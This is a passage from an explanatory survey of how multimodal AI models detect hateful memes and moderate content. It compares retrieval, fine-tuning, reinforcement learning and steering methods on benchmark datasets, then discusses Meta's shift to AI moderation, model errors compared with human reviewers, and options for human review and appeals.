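| PrideMM, 472 memes about LGBTQ+ people | CLIP | 75.2% | 75.9% |
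| PrideMM | LongCLIP | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The gains amount to two to four memes per test set, and the loss on PrideMM to about three. Tzelepi and Mezaris attribute the loss to PrideMM's long captions. CLIP cuts off the end of 489 of them, while LongCLIP processes far more of the text, which they argue makes the descriptions redundant. If so, the descriptions may have helped CLIP partly by replacing the text that was cut off.

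With an additional training technique that focuses on memes MiniGPT-4 had misclassified, the system reached 87.2% on Harm-C, compared with 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Sharma and Patil's study, apparently on the same memes. But the classifier reached 85.6% without MiniGPT-4, so most of the system's lead comes from training on the annotators' labels. MiniGPT-4 itself misclassified 36% of the training memes.

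*MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of a small model with help beating a strong recent one without it. The system retrieves rules instead of facts, such as the rule that jokes or games that normalise non-consensual sexual behaviour are harmful. For each meme, the model first writes its own interpretation. It then receives up to three rules that suggest the meme is harmful and three that suggest it is harmless, and decides which apply.

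On the MemeMind dataset, the rules and this reasoning process raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 73.2% to 87.0%, while GPT-5.5 reached 77.9% without them. However, a larger model had derived the rules from MemeMind's labelled training memes, so they gave Qwen guidance on what the annotators counted as harmful. GPT-5.5 lacked this guidance and found only 57% of the harmful memes. Gu and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether Qwen would keep its lead if both models had the rules.

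The rules seem to capture more than the habits of a single team. With the rules from MemeMind, Qwen's accuracy on PrideMM rose from 64.7% to 77.5%, about as high as that of the best classifiers trained on PrideMM itself.

When Gu and colleagues replaced the reasoning process with a standard prompt that included the retrieved rules, Qwen's accuracy on MemeMind fell to 64.6%, almost 9 points lower than with no help. The published scores imply that Qwen then found only about 27% of the harmful memes, compared with 61% when it had no rules. Gu and colleagues think the conflicting rules distracted the model. Brook and Markov's network had a similar problem weighing background knowledge, although Qwen is far more capable.

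### Looking things up on the live web

None of these systems searches the web when a post arrives. A search should help most with codes and events that are newer than a model's training data and not yet in any database. It could also help with older references, since even the strongest model in MemeBench missed some of them.

*Learn Before You Judge* (2026) comes closest to a live search. One language model writes one or two Wikipedia queries for each meme, and another uses the results to explain the text, the picture and the connection between them. Both models also receive the correct label and the target of the attack, which is reasonable for preparing background material from labelled memes. But a moderator doesn't have this information in advance. A moderator who doesn't already know that a meme attacks Jews may search for something other than antisemitic meanings, or see no reason to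 search at all.

There seems to be no published test from 2026 of whether live search reduces the moderation errors of a strong multimodal model. Live search could also add errors like those Brook and Markov found. For example, a search for "88" will return its neo-Nazi meaning, which could lead the model to flag a photograph of a great-grandmother's 88th birthday cake.

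## Training models on knowledge, examples and borderline cases

A system that looks up background has to do so for every new post. A platform can instead train a model in advance, so that the model needs only the post itself to make a decision. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on memes labelled "hateful" or "benign". In *Learn Before You Judge*, this raised the macro-F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Hateful Memes dataset from 60.19 to 75.15.

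More elaborate methods have raised the score above 80. Some train the model to compare memes with similar ones or to explain a meme before judging it. Others teach it background knowledge before training it to judge memes. Another method adjusts the model's internal states while it processes a meme, without changing its parameters.

### Comparing a meme with labelled ones

*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RA-HMD. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent memes and let a program measure how similar two memes are.

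1. The researchers fine-tune a multimodal model to answer "hateful" or "benign". At the same time, they train a small network that turns the model's internal state into an embedding, and a simple classifier that reads the embedding.
2. They freeze the large model and continue training the two small parts. For each training meme, a program finds a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. Training moves the meme's embedding closer to the first and further from the second.
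3. To judge a new meme, the system uses the simple classifier. Alternatively, it finds the most similar labelled memes and lets them vote, with closer memes counting for more.

The second step minimises this quantity, called a contrastive loss:

loss = −log( e^s₁ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂) )

Here s₁ is the similarity to the meme with the same label, and s₂ to the one with the opposite label. If the two are equal, the loss is 0.69. If s₁ is 0.9 and s₂ is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. This training suits the near-copies in Hateful Memes, such as the skunk and the roses.

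With Qwen2-VL-7B, RA-HMD classified 82.1% of the Hateful Memes test set correctly, compared with 78.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MAMI, the figures were 79.9% and 72.4%. When the researchers combined RA-HMD's first two steps into one, accuracy on Hateful Memes fell to 77.8%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

RA-HMD builds on the system in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It keeps that system's main practical advantage, which is that a platform can add newly labelled memes to the collection used for voting without retraining the model.

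### Rewarding explanations that lead to correct verdicts

RA-HMD's classifier doesn't explain its verdicts. In explain-then-detect, a model explains the meme before giving its verdict, so a human moderator can check the explanation. However, *ExPO-HM* found that this usually makes the verdicts worse. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a macro-F1 of 75.0 on Hateful Memes when it answered directly and 74.5 when it explained first. The drop was larger on MAMI (78.1 to 72.8) and on PrideMM, the dataset of memes about LGBTQ+ people (75.6 to 68.3).

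Reinforcement learning offers a way to improve the explanations without writing model answers for them. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several explanations and verdicts for the same meme, and a program gives each response a reward. The program then computes each response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

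Suppose two of four responses reach the correct verdict, and correct responses get a reward of 1 while incorrect ones get 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses have an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones −1. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. But a response with a nonsensical explanation also gets +1 if it guesses the verdict correctly. In *ExPO-HM*, ordinary GRPO reached 74.5 on Hateful Memes, no better than fine-tuning.

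ExPO-HM, the system that gives the paper its title, changes the training in three ways, which imitate how companies train human moderators.

1. The model first learns to name the type of attack and the group attacked, using a prompt that defines each category as a policy manual would. "Inferiority", for example, means claiming that a group is less worthy or less important.
2. The first half of the reinforcement learning uses only these detailed questions. The second half mixes them equally with the simple question of whether the meme is hateful.
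3. The program also measures how certain the model is of its verdict after it has written the explanation, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the model's uncertainty, where p is the probability of each possible answer. It is 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and about 0.1 when the model gives one of them a probability of 98.7%. A correct verdict with a probability of at least 98.7% receives a bonus of 0.2. A wrong verdict in that range receives a penalty of 0.05, but it receives the 0.2 bonus if its probability is below 89%. The aim is to make the model confident only when its explanation supports the right answer.

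Adding these changes one at a time raised macro-F1 on Hateful Memes from 74.5 to 75.8, then 78.4, then 81.1. The 74.5 baseline was also trained on the detailed labels, so the labels alone can't explain the gain. The policy manual raised the score for yes-or-no verdicts by only 1.3 points, but it raised the score for naming the type of attack from 61.2 to 70.8.

Three people also rated ExPO-HM's explanations. They found that its verdict always followed logically from its explanation, though this can happen even when the explanation gets the meme partly wrong. They gave the explanations an average of only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, where 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

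*Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemeReason, which also combines fine-tuning with GRPO. The model first learns from reasoning written by another model, then receives rewards for both its verdicts and its explanations. *Learn Before You Judge* lists a macro-F1 of 79.0 on Hateful Memes for MemeReason with Qwen3-VL-8B as the underlying model.

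This score is probably not comparable with the others. The same table gives MemeReason a weighted F1 of 81.0, an average that weights each class by its size. About half of the usual test memes are hateful, so the two averages should be nearly equal, as they are for the other systems. The two-point gap is possible only on a less balanced selection of memes.

### Learning the background first

ProKDA, the system in *Learn Before You Judge* (September 2026), separates the explanation from the verdict during training.

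1. GPT-4o writes the Wikipedia-based background text described earlier for each training meme. Given only the meme, Qwen learns to write this text, along with the correct label and the group attacked.
2. Qwen then learns to answer only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the meme is hateful.
3. A program measures how sure Qwen is about each training meme. Qwen then trains further on the borderline cases, those where it is less than 60% sure. (For the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the limit is 80%.)

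The third stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred response is simply the correct answer and the rejected response is the opposite one. For each pair, training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂) ] )

The current model gives the correct answer a probability of p₁ and the wrong one p₂. Before this stage began, the model gave them probabilities of q₁ and q₂. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

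Suppose Qwen gives a hateful meme a 45% chance of being hateful ("yes") and a 55% chance of being harmless ("no"). Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training on the pair raises "yes" to 60% and lowers "no" to 40%, the model's verdict becomes correct and the loss falls to 0.44 with β set to 1.

Once trained, ProKDA needs neither GPT-4o nor Wikipedia. It gives its verdict immediately and explains it only when prompted separately.

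### Scores on the standard test sets

The table compares the methods on the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All figures are macro-F1, as listed in *Learn Before You Judge*.

| Training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.19 | 47.31 | 51.10 |
| Labels only | 75.15 | 78.37 | 77.71 |
| Background text and label in one response | 70.93 | 74.34 | 76.48 |
| RA-HMD | 80.1 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
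| ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| ProKDA | 83.41 | 83.08 | 80.27 |

ProKDA scores 23 points higher than the untrained model on Hateful Memes, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 15 of those points. On PrideMM, RA-HMD adds almost nothing to ordinary fine-tuning, and ProKDA adds 2.6 points. ProKDA's lead over ExPO-HM on Hateful Memes is about 23 of the 1,000 test memes. Each score has a margin of error of about that size, so it isn't certain which is better.

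The untrained model can do better than its scores in the first row. The question in ProKDA's prompt was only "Is it hateful?", even for MAMI, where the labels are about misogyny. In *ExPO-HM*'s tests, the same untrained model scored 63.4 on MAMI instead of 47.31, probably because of a better prompt.

*Learn Before You Judge* concludes that training for the task matters more than model size. This is true of the open models it compares, which have up to 72 billion parameters. But Bhaskar and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 84.8 on MAMI for GPT-5-mini without any training for the task, slightly above ProKDA's 83.08. On Hateful Memes, where training can teach a model the annotators' habits, GPT-5-mini trailed ProKDA by about ten points.

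*Learn Before You Judge* and *ExPO-HM* both left OpenAI's models out of their comparisons because safety filters can block requests about hateful memes. *ExPO-HM* reports that the filters blocked over 30% of its requests to OpenAI's reasoning models. The results therefore don't show how the trained systems compare with the strongest models of 2026.

### Why explanations hurt in one design and help in another

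Training Qwen to write ProKDA's background text and the label in a single response lowered its macro-F1 to 70.93, about 4 points below training on labels alone. Training it on the texts first and the labels afterwards gave 81.76, even without the borderline stage. Both cases used the same texts, so the texts can't explain the difference.

*Learn Before You Judge* attributes it to interference between the two tasks. This may happen because ordinary fine-tuning adds up the model's errors over all the tokens in a response. If the explanation has a hundred tokens and the verdict has only one, training mostly corrects the wording of the explanation. ProKDA's second stage trains the model only on the verdict.

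A mismatch between training and use may also contribute. During training, the model learns to give verdicts after reading GPT-4o's explanations, which are usually sound because GPT-4o was given the correct label. On a new meme, the model relies on its own explanation, which may be wrong. A wrong explanation can lead to a wrong verdict, as when false background made a joke about Bill Cosby seem like a harmless sitcom scene. ProKDA avoids the problem by answering without an explanation.

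ExPO-HM keeps the explanation but trains the model on its own explanations, rewarding those that lead to correct verdicts. In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen on explanations written by people gave a macro-F1 of 72.2, compared with 74.1 for fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels. After the full reinforcement learning, the model that had started with explanations scored 79.2, and the one that had started with labels scored 73.5. The human explanations apparently helped, but Qwen's verdicts improved only after it had also trained on its own explanations.

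Researchers can't tell from the published results how much each cause contributes to the loss in ProKDA's test. They could find out by taking the model that learned texts and labels together and having it give a verdict without an explanation. If its score rose to about 75, the loss would come from relying on faulty explanations. If it stayed near 71, the more likely cause would be training on texts and labels together.

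ProKDA's explanation plays no part in its verdict, which is a disadvantage for human moderators. Three raters gave its explanations an average of 3.67 out of 5 for soundness, compared with 2.14 for the untrained model, but they rated only explanations of hateful memes. When ProKDA wrongly flags a harmless meme, it might produce an equally fluent explanation of why the meme is hateful, and a busy moderator might accept it.

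### How much the background knowledge contributes

The researchers also trained versions of ProKDA without some of its stages. The table shows their macro-F1 on Hateful Memes.

| Stages of training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 71.07 | 75.15 |
| Background, then verdicts | 76.02 | 81.76 |
| Verdicts, then borderline cases | 75.80 | 80.27 |
| Background, verdicts, borderline cases | 80.19 | 83.41 |

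For the larger model, the background stage adds 6.6 points without the borderline stage but only 3.1 with it. The two stages seem to correct many of the same errors. Without the background stage, the larger model still reaches 80.27, about as high as RA-HMD. For the smaller model, the background stage adds 4 to 5 points with or without the borderline stage.

Even the 3.1 points may not come from facts. The response that Qwen learns in the first stage includes the label, so this stage gives it extra practice on the question it is tested on. The response also names the group attacked, which the version trained only on verdicts never learns. GPT-4o was given the label and the target when it wrote the background, and was instructed to look for knowledge that explains the "hateful implication", so its texts contain an argument for the annotators' verdict as well as facts.

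The paper's appendices don't separate these influences. They compare ProKDA's texts for 100 hateful memes with explanations that GPT-4o wrote from the memes and human labels, without Wikipedia. Two language models used as judges chose the texts based on Wikipedia more than 80% of the time, and human raters also tended to prefer them. Using Wikipedia seems to have made the texts more informative, but the researchers didn't train Qwen on the explanations written without it to see whether its verdicts would be worse.

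Two further versions of the first stage would help to show whether ProKDA's gain comes from the facts retrieved from Wikipedia. In one, Qwen would learn only the label and the target group. In the other, it would learn explanations that GPT-4o wrote without Wikipedia. If the second version did as well as ProKDA, the gain would come from GPT-4o's reasoning or the extra training, not the retrieved facts.

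Some of ProKDA's remaining errors have little to do with facts. One meme shows two people in a kitchen making "vegetable soup". According to the paper, the people have an intellectual disability, and the meme uses "vegetable" as an insult. ProKDA failed to recognise the disability, so information about the insult did not help. In another case, the label itself is debatable. The meme is a crude sexual joke about a goat, and according to the paper it dehumanises men as a group. ProKDA treated it as ordinary humour, as many people would.

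### Adjusting a model's internal states

All the methods so far change the model's parameters or add new parts to it. Bhaskar and colleagues tried something lighter for FBHM, their set of memes built from 25 rhetorical devices and ten target groups. As a model reads a meme, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each of its layers. The researchers learn a second list, a steering vector, for each layer and add it to the hidden state:

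h′ = h + c × α × v

In this formula, h is the original hidden state, v is the steering vector, and h′ is the adjusted state that the model passes on. α scales the vector at that layer, and c scales the whole adjustment. Training determines v and α, and the researchers then choose c by trying 21 values between 0.5 and 2.5.

The training set contains 500 memes, ten versions of each of 50 base memes. For each one, the researchers give the unmodified model a prompt with 32 other labelled memes and record how likely it is to begin its answer with each possible word. They then train the vectors so that the steered model, without any examples in its prompt, gives similar probabilities and favours the correct label.

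The method needs few computing resources. It learns about 131,000 parameters for a typical 32-layer model, compared with 29.4 million for a common form of partial fine-tuning. Putting 32 examples in the prompt instead would lengthen the input from about 756 tokens to more than 21,000.

The table shows results on the 4,500 FBHM test memes for models the researchers had not fine-tuned. The last two columns are again calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1.

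| Model | Macro-F1: before → after steering | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.99 → 72.78 | 71% → 83% | 78% → 38% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.53 → 58.08 | 97% → 74% | 98% → 58% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.84 → 52.48 | 75% → 98% | 80% → 86% |

Steering improved Qwen3 by almost 27 points, with clear gains on both hateful and harmless memes. InternVL gained less than 6 points and ended up flagging nearly everything. Its accuracy of 70.0% is little better than it would get by always answering "hateful". Pixtral flagged far fewer memes than before, but still flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The method's effect clearly depends on the model, and the paper offers only a tentative explanation for InternVL's poor response.

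Bhaskar and colleagues describe steering as a way to transfer the reasoning from the 32 examples into the vectors. But Qwen3 scored only 48.65 with the examples in its prompt, so imitating that prompt can't explain a score of 72.78. Most of the gain presumably comes from the part of the training that uses the correct labels.

The researchers also report that partial fine-tuning on the same 500 memes was nearly useless, and Qwen3 scored 46.64. This comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning. When they repeated the comparison with versions of Qwen3 they had already trained on Hateful Memes or MAMI, all three versions scored almost the same as the original model on every test set. The fine-tuning apparently taught the models very little, so a better-tuned procedure might do more.

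With steering, Qwen3 still made mistakes with disguised lettering, counterspeech and "opposite day" jokes, though fewer than it did with 32 examples in its prompt. Steering also requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their commercial models.

### Tests on new kinds of meme

A platform needs a model that can judge memes unlike those it trained on. Most of the scores above are weak evidence that a model can do this, because the training and test memes come from the same collection. *ExPO-HM* and *Learn Before You Judge* use three collections each, but neither paper trains a system on one and tests it on another.

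The steering experiment is a slightly harder test because the 50 base memes used for training don't appear in the test set, so Qwen3 has to handle new pictures and jokes. But the same researchers designed and labelled all the memes around the same devices and target groups, so it may mainly have learned their labelling conventions.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the steered models on Hateful Memes and MAMI to check that steering hadn't damaged their performance there. Qwen3's scores hardly changed, while InternVL's accuracy on MAMI fell from 74.2% to 69.7%. However, the researchers chose a separate value of c for each collection. A platform that receives all kinds of memes in one stream would have to use a single value or find a way to choose one for each post.

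The most relevant test is of RA-HMD, which Mei and colleagues trained on one collection of memes and tested on another. They trained it on HarMeme, which covers COVID-19, to test it on Hateful Memes, and trained it on Hateful Memes to test it on the other collections. RA-HMD classified each meme by a vote among labelled memes from the training portion of the new collection. The table shows its accuracy with Qwen2-VL-7B and the results of GPT-4o, which was not trained on any of the collections but received a prompt optimised for each.

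| Test set | RA-HMD trained on the same set | RA-HMD trained on another set, with voting | Ordinary fine-tuning on another set, four examples in the prompt | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 82.1% | 69.3% | 60.6% | 71.3% |
| HarMeme | 88.1% | 81.7% | 62.4% | 72.9% |
| MAMI | 79.9% | 75.6% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| PrideMM | 78.1% | 69.3% | 55.4% | 75.3% |

RA-HMD handled the change much better than the ordinary fine-tuned model. It still scored 4 to 13 points lower than when it was trained on the right collection, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat it on three of the four sets.

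The vote among labelled memes was essential when the training and test memes came from different collections. When RA-HMD used its simple classifier instead, its accuracy was 55.4% on Hateful Memes and 52.2% on HarMeme, although the classifier had worked as well as the vote when the memes came from the same collection. The embeddings could still be used to find similar memes, but the classifier's boundary between hateful and harmless memes no longer fitted the new collection.

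In this test, RA-HMD therefore received no new training but had many new labels, including 8,500 for Hateful Memes. Mei and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving until each vote included about 20 similar memes, so a platform would need a reasonable number of relevant examples. It could collect them within days for a widely shared meme template, but it would have few or none for a new code that has appeared in only a handful of posts.

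The rules that Gu and colleagues derived from one collection of memes improved Qwen's verdicts on PrideMM without any labels from PrideMM, so some guidance carries over between collections. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of ExPO-HM or ProKDA. Researchers could train both on Hateful Memes and test them on FBHM, where ordinary fine-tuning on Hateful Memes brought no improvement. If ProKDA's first stage teaches background knowledge, it should help with at least those FBHM memes that refer to the same events and stereotypes as the training memes.

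## Model judgments compared with those of human moderators

Platforms that don't use multimodal language models to judge posts usually rely on older classifiers and on human moderators with long queues. Like the models, these moderators miss jokes and misread foreign references. Most tests so far compare models with annotators who had guidelines, training and time, rather than with moderators at work.

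### Six models and professional reviewers on 1,500 videos

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) directly compared models with human moderators on brand safety, the practice of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. The researchers work at Zefr, a brand-safety company. They took 500 videos from each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which counts as a risk because an alcohol brand, for example, must not target children. The videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and were in a dozen languages, with about a third in English.

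Professional reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video and judged that 823 of the 1,500 belonged in their category. The models received the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript, plus the video itself (Gemini) or still frames from it (GPT and Llama). The models answered questions such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put it in the category.

In the table, the shares of videos found and wrongly flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall for each category.

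| System | F1 | Risky videos found | Other videos flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 83% | 7% | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 85% | 9% | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.90 | 96% | 20% | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 98% | 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | 95% | 17% | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.86 | 86% | 16% | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 97% | 2% | $974 |

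The human reviewers cost about 65 cents per video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the risky videos as the reviewers did, but it wrongly flagged about 150 others, while the reviewers wrongly flagged 13.

The human score is probably too high, however, because a reviewer was counted as wrong only if a senior colleague, who checked a sample of the reviews, overruled the verdict. A model was counted as wrong whenever it differed from the final label, which in most cases was the reviewer's own. In one case that the colleague corrected, the reviewer had decided that a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, did not belong in the death and injury category, while all six models had put it there. A second team of reviewers judging the same videos independently would have been a fairer standard.

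The study also provides little evidence about implicit meaning. None of its categories covers hate, and in 89% of the risky videos the risk was apparent in at least two of the text, sound and picture. The models still scored between 0.84 and 0.87 when given only text, though text alone would not be enough to judge the skunk meme.

Even so, the models made some familiar mistakes. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The three Gemini models mistook adult content about sex toys for children's content, probably because of the word "toys". None of the six recognised a children's story told by someone in a furry costume. Levi and colleagues say the models generally did worse outside English, but they report scores only by category.

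They suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. With Flash-Lite, people would still have to check about 900 of the 1,500 videos, and the total cost would fall by a little over a third. The saving would be larger on a platform where most posts are harmless. If 2.7% of posts were unsafe, as in the random sample from Bluesky, and the error rates stayed the same, people would have to check about 19% of posts.

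But the reviewers would never see what the filter missed. The filter missed 5% of the risky videos here, whereas GPT-5 missed 72% of the hateful memes in AHA-Memes. A first filter with a 72% miss rate would leave most of the hateful content up, however good the reviewers were.

### What Meta has tested

The six models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years. It has begun to use the new tools on real posts. According to Bloomberg, they are built on large language models.

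According to a companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and lets the system take over only when it has consistently done better than existing methods. This standard is stricter than comparison with an average reviewer if Meta applies it separately to each kind of violation.

The early results on these two pages concern scams, impersonation, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Neither page gives a result for hate speech or for any single language. Meta says the systems can understand regional code words, emoji and slang. However, its example of a subtle case is a fake sports shop, which the system recognised from a real logo, unusually low prices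 and a suspicious web address, and recognising a coded insult takes different knowledge.

Meta also says that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. In a language with few or no reviewers, a model could improve moderation even if it performed much worse than it does in English, because the alternative may be almost no moderation. But the 98% figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

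Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June. The company aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

### The employees' account and Meta's reply

On November 25, 2026, the *Guardian* published complaints from several unnamed Meta employees about the company's AI moderation systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), they said the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said layoffs had hit the staff who could correct such errors. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half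 or two-thirds of their people. One employee had several times taken a problem to a specific team and found that the whole team was gone.

Meta called claims of politically biased enforcement baseless. In the statement, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal, and mentioned a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and directs the post to moderators likely to understand it.

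Both accounts are hard to check. Employees hear about the cases that go wrong, so they can describe a type of error but not how often it happens. Meta can count errors, but it has given only the two averages, not the data behind them.

The number of disputed takedowns doesn't show how models compare with human moderators either. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the *Guardian*'s report doesn't specify how many of these involved AI, and Repro Uncensored may simply have received more reports.

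Some of the best-known errors of the autumn had causes other than misread posts. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. According to Wallace, the company later explained that its network security systems had reacted to an automated tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. A better understanding of irony would not have prevented this serious mistake.

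In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". This was an error in a feature for readers, not a moderation decision. But translation can also make moderation less accurate, and a model given only this translation would have mistaken an insult for support.

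### How an average can improve while hard cases get worse

The employees and Meta could both be right, because most posts are easier to judge than the ones the employees describe. The table shows an invented example of 10,000 posts, a tenth of which depend on implicit meaning.

| Kind of post | Number | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning on the surface | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 270 (3%) |
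| Implicit meaning | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 295 (29.5%) |
| All posts | 10,000 | 650 | 565 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators overall, but almost 50% more on the implicit posts. The same could happen if the second row contained posts in Arabic or Bengali. Likewise, a system could find 10% more violations overall by catching many more scams, even if it caught fewer coded insults.

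In Levi and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's performance varied by category in a way that its overall F1 of 0.87 does not show. It had an F1 of 0.93 in two of the three categories, but it found only 64% of the videos about death, injury and conflict.

A strong recent model may instead recognize more slang and sarcasm than a tired reviewer, in which case Meta's average would understate the model's advantage on hard cases. The two published figures are consistent with either possibility.

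They also leave out the human reviewers' error rate. If reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means an error rate of 8.7%, and if they get 2% wrong, it means about 1.7%. If the 13% refers to a drop in the error rate, the total number of mistakes can still rise when the system makes more decisions. With 15% more decisions, the total would be about the same as before. One employee told the *Guardian* that automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they are faster than people, which is consistent with Meta's claim of a lower error rate.

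A model's mistakes are also likely to cluster. A model that misreads one copy of a meme will tend to misread the others, whereas ten human reviewers who see copies of it will probably not all misread it. Platforms run by different companies may even share the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European civil-society organisation ECNL, notes that most platforms adapt existing models instead of developing their own, so choices made in training one model can affect moderation on several platforms.

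A breakdown by language and type of violation would show where the gains are. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has asked for something similar. Its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed possible benefits such as fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material, but wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

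### Choosing the posts that people review

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation for an industry-wide report, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The consultation covers how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how platforms should decide which posts people should review. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so its report may contain better evidence than Meta has published.

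The usual proposal is to let the model decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to people. A model can score each post, for example with the probability that it breaks the rules. A platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.20 and have people judge the rest.

Sending a model's least certain verdicts to human reviewers works only to the extent that the model is unsure when it is wrong. Suppose a model makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 posts, and the platform can have people review 1,000 of them. If the model's confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, those 1,000 posts would contain about 80 of the mistakes. If half of all mistakes were among the 1,000 least certain verdicts, reviewers could correct up to 400, and the other 400 would still go unreviewed.

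Some evidence suggests the scores are useful. GPT-5.4's results on sarcasm suggest that a model may rank posts sensibly even when its yes-or-no answers are poor. *Learn Before You Judge* showed that the memes a model is unsure about are useful for training, but it did not show what share of the model's errors occur on those memes.

The scores may be least useful for implicit hate, because a model that misses the hidden meaning has no basis for reporting uncertainty. When Van and Wu showed GPT-4o the meme with the pun on Down syndrome, it put the probability of hate at zero, so no threshold above zero would have sent the meme to a person. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, also warns in its submission to the Board that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make harmful posts look benign when there isn't enough context. It gives the example of an ordinary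 emoji that stands for Jews because of how its name sounds.

A platform could instead ask several models to judge each post and send the ones they disagree on to human moderators. In Levi and colleagues' examples, the models disagreed about the "grass dealer" and sex toy videos, so a person would have checked both. But all six models were wrong about the caffeine video and the children's story, so no one would have checked those. The examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

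A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every language or type of post, given how rarely GPT-5 flagged Arabic memes and how often GPT-5-mini flagged harmless English ones. A platform would need labelled posts from each language and type of violation to set separate thresholds.

High stakes are another reason to involve people, one that doesn't depend on the model's reported confidence. In a filing to Brazil's electoral court, Meta listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Ordinary users have no such guarantee. A platform could hardly offer it to everyone, but it could extend it to types of post on which tests have found many errors, such as counterspeech that quotes the hate it rejects.

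Under all these arrangements, reviewers who once saw a mix of posts would see mostly ambiguous ones, which take more time and often require reading the surrounding thread or knowing a dialect. Their error rate would rise even if they worked as well as before. Comparing that rate with the model's record on easy posts would make the model look better than it is. If the employees' account is accurate, such a plan is also hard to reconcile with cuts of half or two-thirds to the teams that would do the work.

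### Appeals and audits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepts that platforms will keep using automation but wants it to assist human moderators rather than replace them. The group's analysis *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026) recommends that users be able to appeal any removal they consider wrong and supply context, and that a human moderator promptly decide the appeal.

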